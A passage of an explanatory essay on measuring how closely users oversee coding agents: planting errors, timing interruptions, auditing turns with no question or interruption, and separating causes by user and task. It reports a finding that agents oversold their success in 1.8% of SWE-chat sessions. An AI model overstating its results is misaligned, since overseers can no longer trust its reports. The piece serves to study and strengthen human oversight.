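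| Rise | Rise | Users give the agent harder work, and both stay alert | The agent makes more errors on the same work | Errors by the same user on the same type of task |

Anthropic's staff figures fit either of the first two rows, because the company published no question rate with them. SWE-chat's steady rates fit none of the rows, but they are no easier to interpret.

### Measuring how much users notice

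The most direct way to estimate d is to plant errors. Suppose that in the later month of the opening example, the team's employer plants 20 errors that the agent won't ask about, and users catch 12. That suggests they also catch about 60% of real errors, so 21 interruptions would mean there were 35 errors that the agent didn't ask about, and users missed 14 of them. If users catch only five of the 20 planted errors, the same calculation gives 84 real errors, of which users missed 63.

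Twenty planted errors are too few for a reliable estimate. Catching 12 of 20 is consistent with a true catch rate of 39% to 78%, or between 6 and 33 missed errors. Catching 120 of 200 would narrow that to between 11 and 19 missed errors.

Anthropic's study of hired testers planted dangerous commands in approval prompts, so it measured approvals, not interruptions. A developer or employer could plant errors in the actions of running agents during ordinary work, but an outside researcher who has only logs can't. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because blatant mistakes would make users look more attentive than they are. People who know about the test may also watch more closely, and the employer has to remove every planted error before it does any damage.

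The time between an agent's error and the user's interruption shows how closely the user is watching. If Ines's agent first edited a test at action 19 of turn 6 and she pressed Esc at action 23, the delay was four actions. An increase from four actions to 40 would be a warning even if the number of interruptions stayed the same. Anyone with full transcripts could measure this delay, including researchers who use SWE-chat, but a reviewer has to decide where each error began. The measure leaves out errors that users never catch, so the average delay could fall if users began to catch only the obvious ones.

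When an agent asks questions, a developer can count how often users accept the option it suggests. Anthropic has the data to do this for Claude Code, and researchers could examine the question dialogs in SWE-chat. The closest published figures are Anthropic's approval rates for permission requests and plans. A high acceptance rate may only mean that the suggestions are good, so developers could learn more by randomly changing the order of the options, or by occasionally suggesting a harmless but clearly inferior one to see whether users notice.

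### Looking for errors that nobody caught

A reviewer can estimate missed errors directly by auditing turns that had no question or interruption. Suppose the later month had 1,000 turns, with at most one error in each. In a sample of 200 turns with no question or interruption, the reviewer should find about three errors if the agent improved and about 13 if the user's attention declined.

The reviewer has to understand the project and may miss some errors too. Employers can audit their own code, and anyone can audit SWE-chat. Anthropic's researchers can't read users' sessions, so they would have to rely on a model to do the audit.

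Some audits of this kind already exist. Baumann and colleagues cite one in which the research lab Transluce found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. Anthropic also looked for harm without waiting for a user to object when it compared auto mode with manual approval. But the comparison covered only sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, so it can't show how common missed errors are in ordinary work.

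Later events reveal some errors that a reviewer would overlook. A user may push back in the next turn or undo the change a week later. Employers and code-hosting companies can follow code for months, while Anthropic says it can't see whether people later use or discard the code from a session. SWE-chat records what users delete before committing, and the researchers checked 100 deletions of agent-written code by hand. In 92 cases, the code didn't reappear in the commit in any form, which shows that users had discarded it, though not necessarily because it was wrong.

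Cursor publishes a measure from later in the process, the share of submitted code changes that are accepted into the project. For changes its cloud agents submitted in June 2026, the share was 67% when the conversation had one turn and 59% when it had 12 or more. Longer conversations probably involve harder work, which may explain the gap. A team may also accept a change without reading it closely, so a rising acceptance rate, like a falling interruption rate, could reflect either a better agent or a less attentive user.

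Omitting sessions that leave no code can distort all these measures. The average success rating in SWE-chat is 73.2 out of 100, but the dataset excludes sessions in which users discarded everything. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if those made up 20% of all sessions and each scored zero, the true average would be 58.6.

### Separating the causes

Researchers can rule out new users and harder tasks as explanations by following the same people doing the same type of work. SWE-chat has 589 users, and 78% of them contributed more than one session, so researchers could compare later sessions with earlier ones for about 460 people. Anthropic could do this with far more users. Its June study of expertise compares similar sessions from the same month, but it doesn't follow individual users over time.

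Matching sessions by type of work matters because the mix of work changes quickly. In that study, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, and the estimated value of the average session rose by 27%. But matching doesn't account for every change, because tasks with the same label can get harder, and the same person gains experience while the model and the product change.

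A benchmark can hold the tasks fixed. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) gave every model the same 61 tasks, with the same final checks. On average, models completed 51.6% when they received the requirements in stages and 64.1% when they also received corrections. The number of corrections ranged from fewer than two per task to about four, depending on the model. The paper warns that a model that gains little from corrections may hardly need them, or may be unable to use them. Benchmarks can show that an agent has improved, but not whether real users still pay attention.

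Only an experiment can show what a particular change to the agent does. *Wink* (2026) tested a system that detects when a coding agent has gone off course and steers it back. In a live trial, engineers intervened 4.2% less per session with the system than without it. The share of tool calls that failed was also lower, at 5.07% compared with 5.29%. Because both groups worked over the same period, new users or harder tasks are unlikely to explain the difference. The lower failure rate suggests that the agent made fewer mistakes, although a failed call is only one kind of mistake and usually an easy one to spot.

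A developer could use the same method to vary how unsure an agent must be before it asks a question. In the opening example, raising a from 30% to 45% would cut missed errors from 28 to 22 if users still caught 60% of the rest. But more frequent questions might make users less attentive. If they caught only 50%, 27.5 errors would get through on average, and almost all the benefit would disappear. The number of questions would rise in either case, so the developer would have to audit both groups for missed errors.
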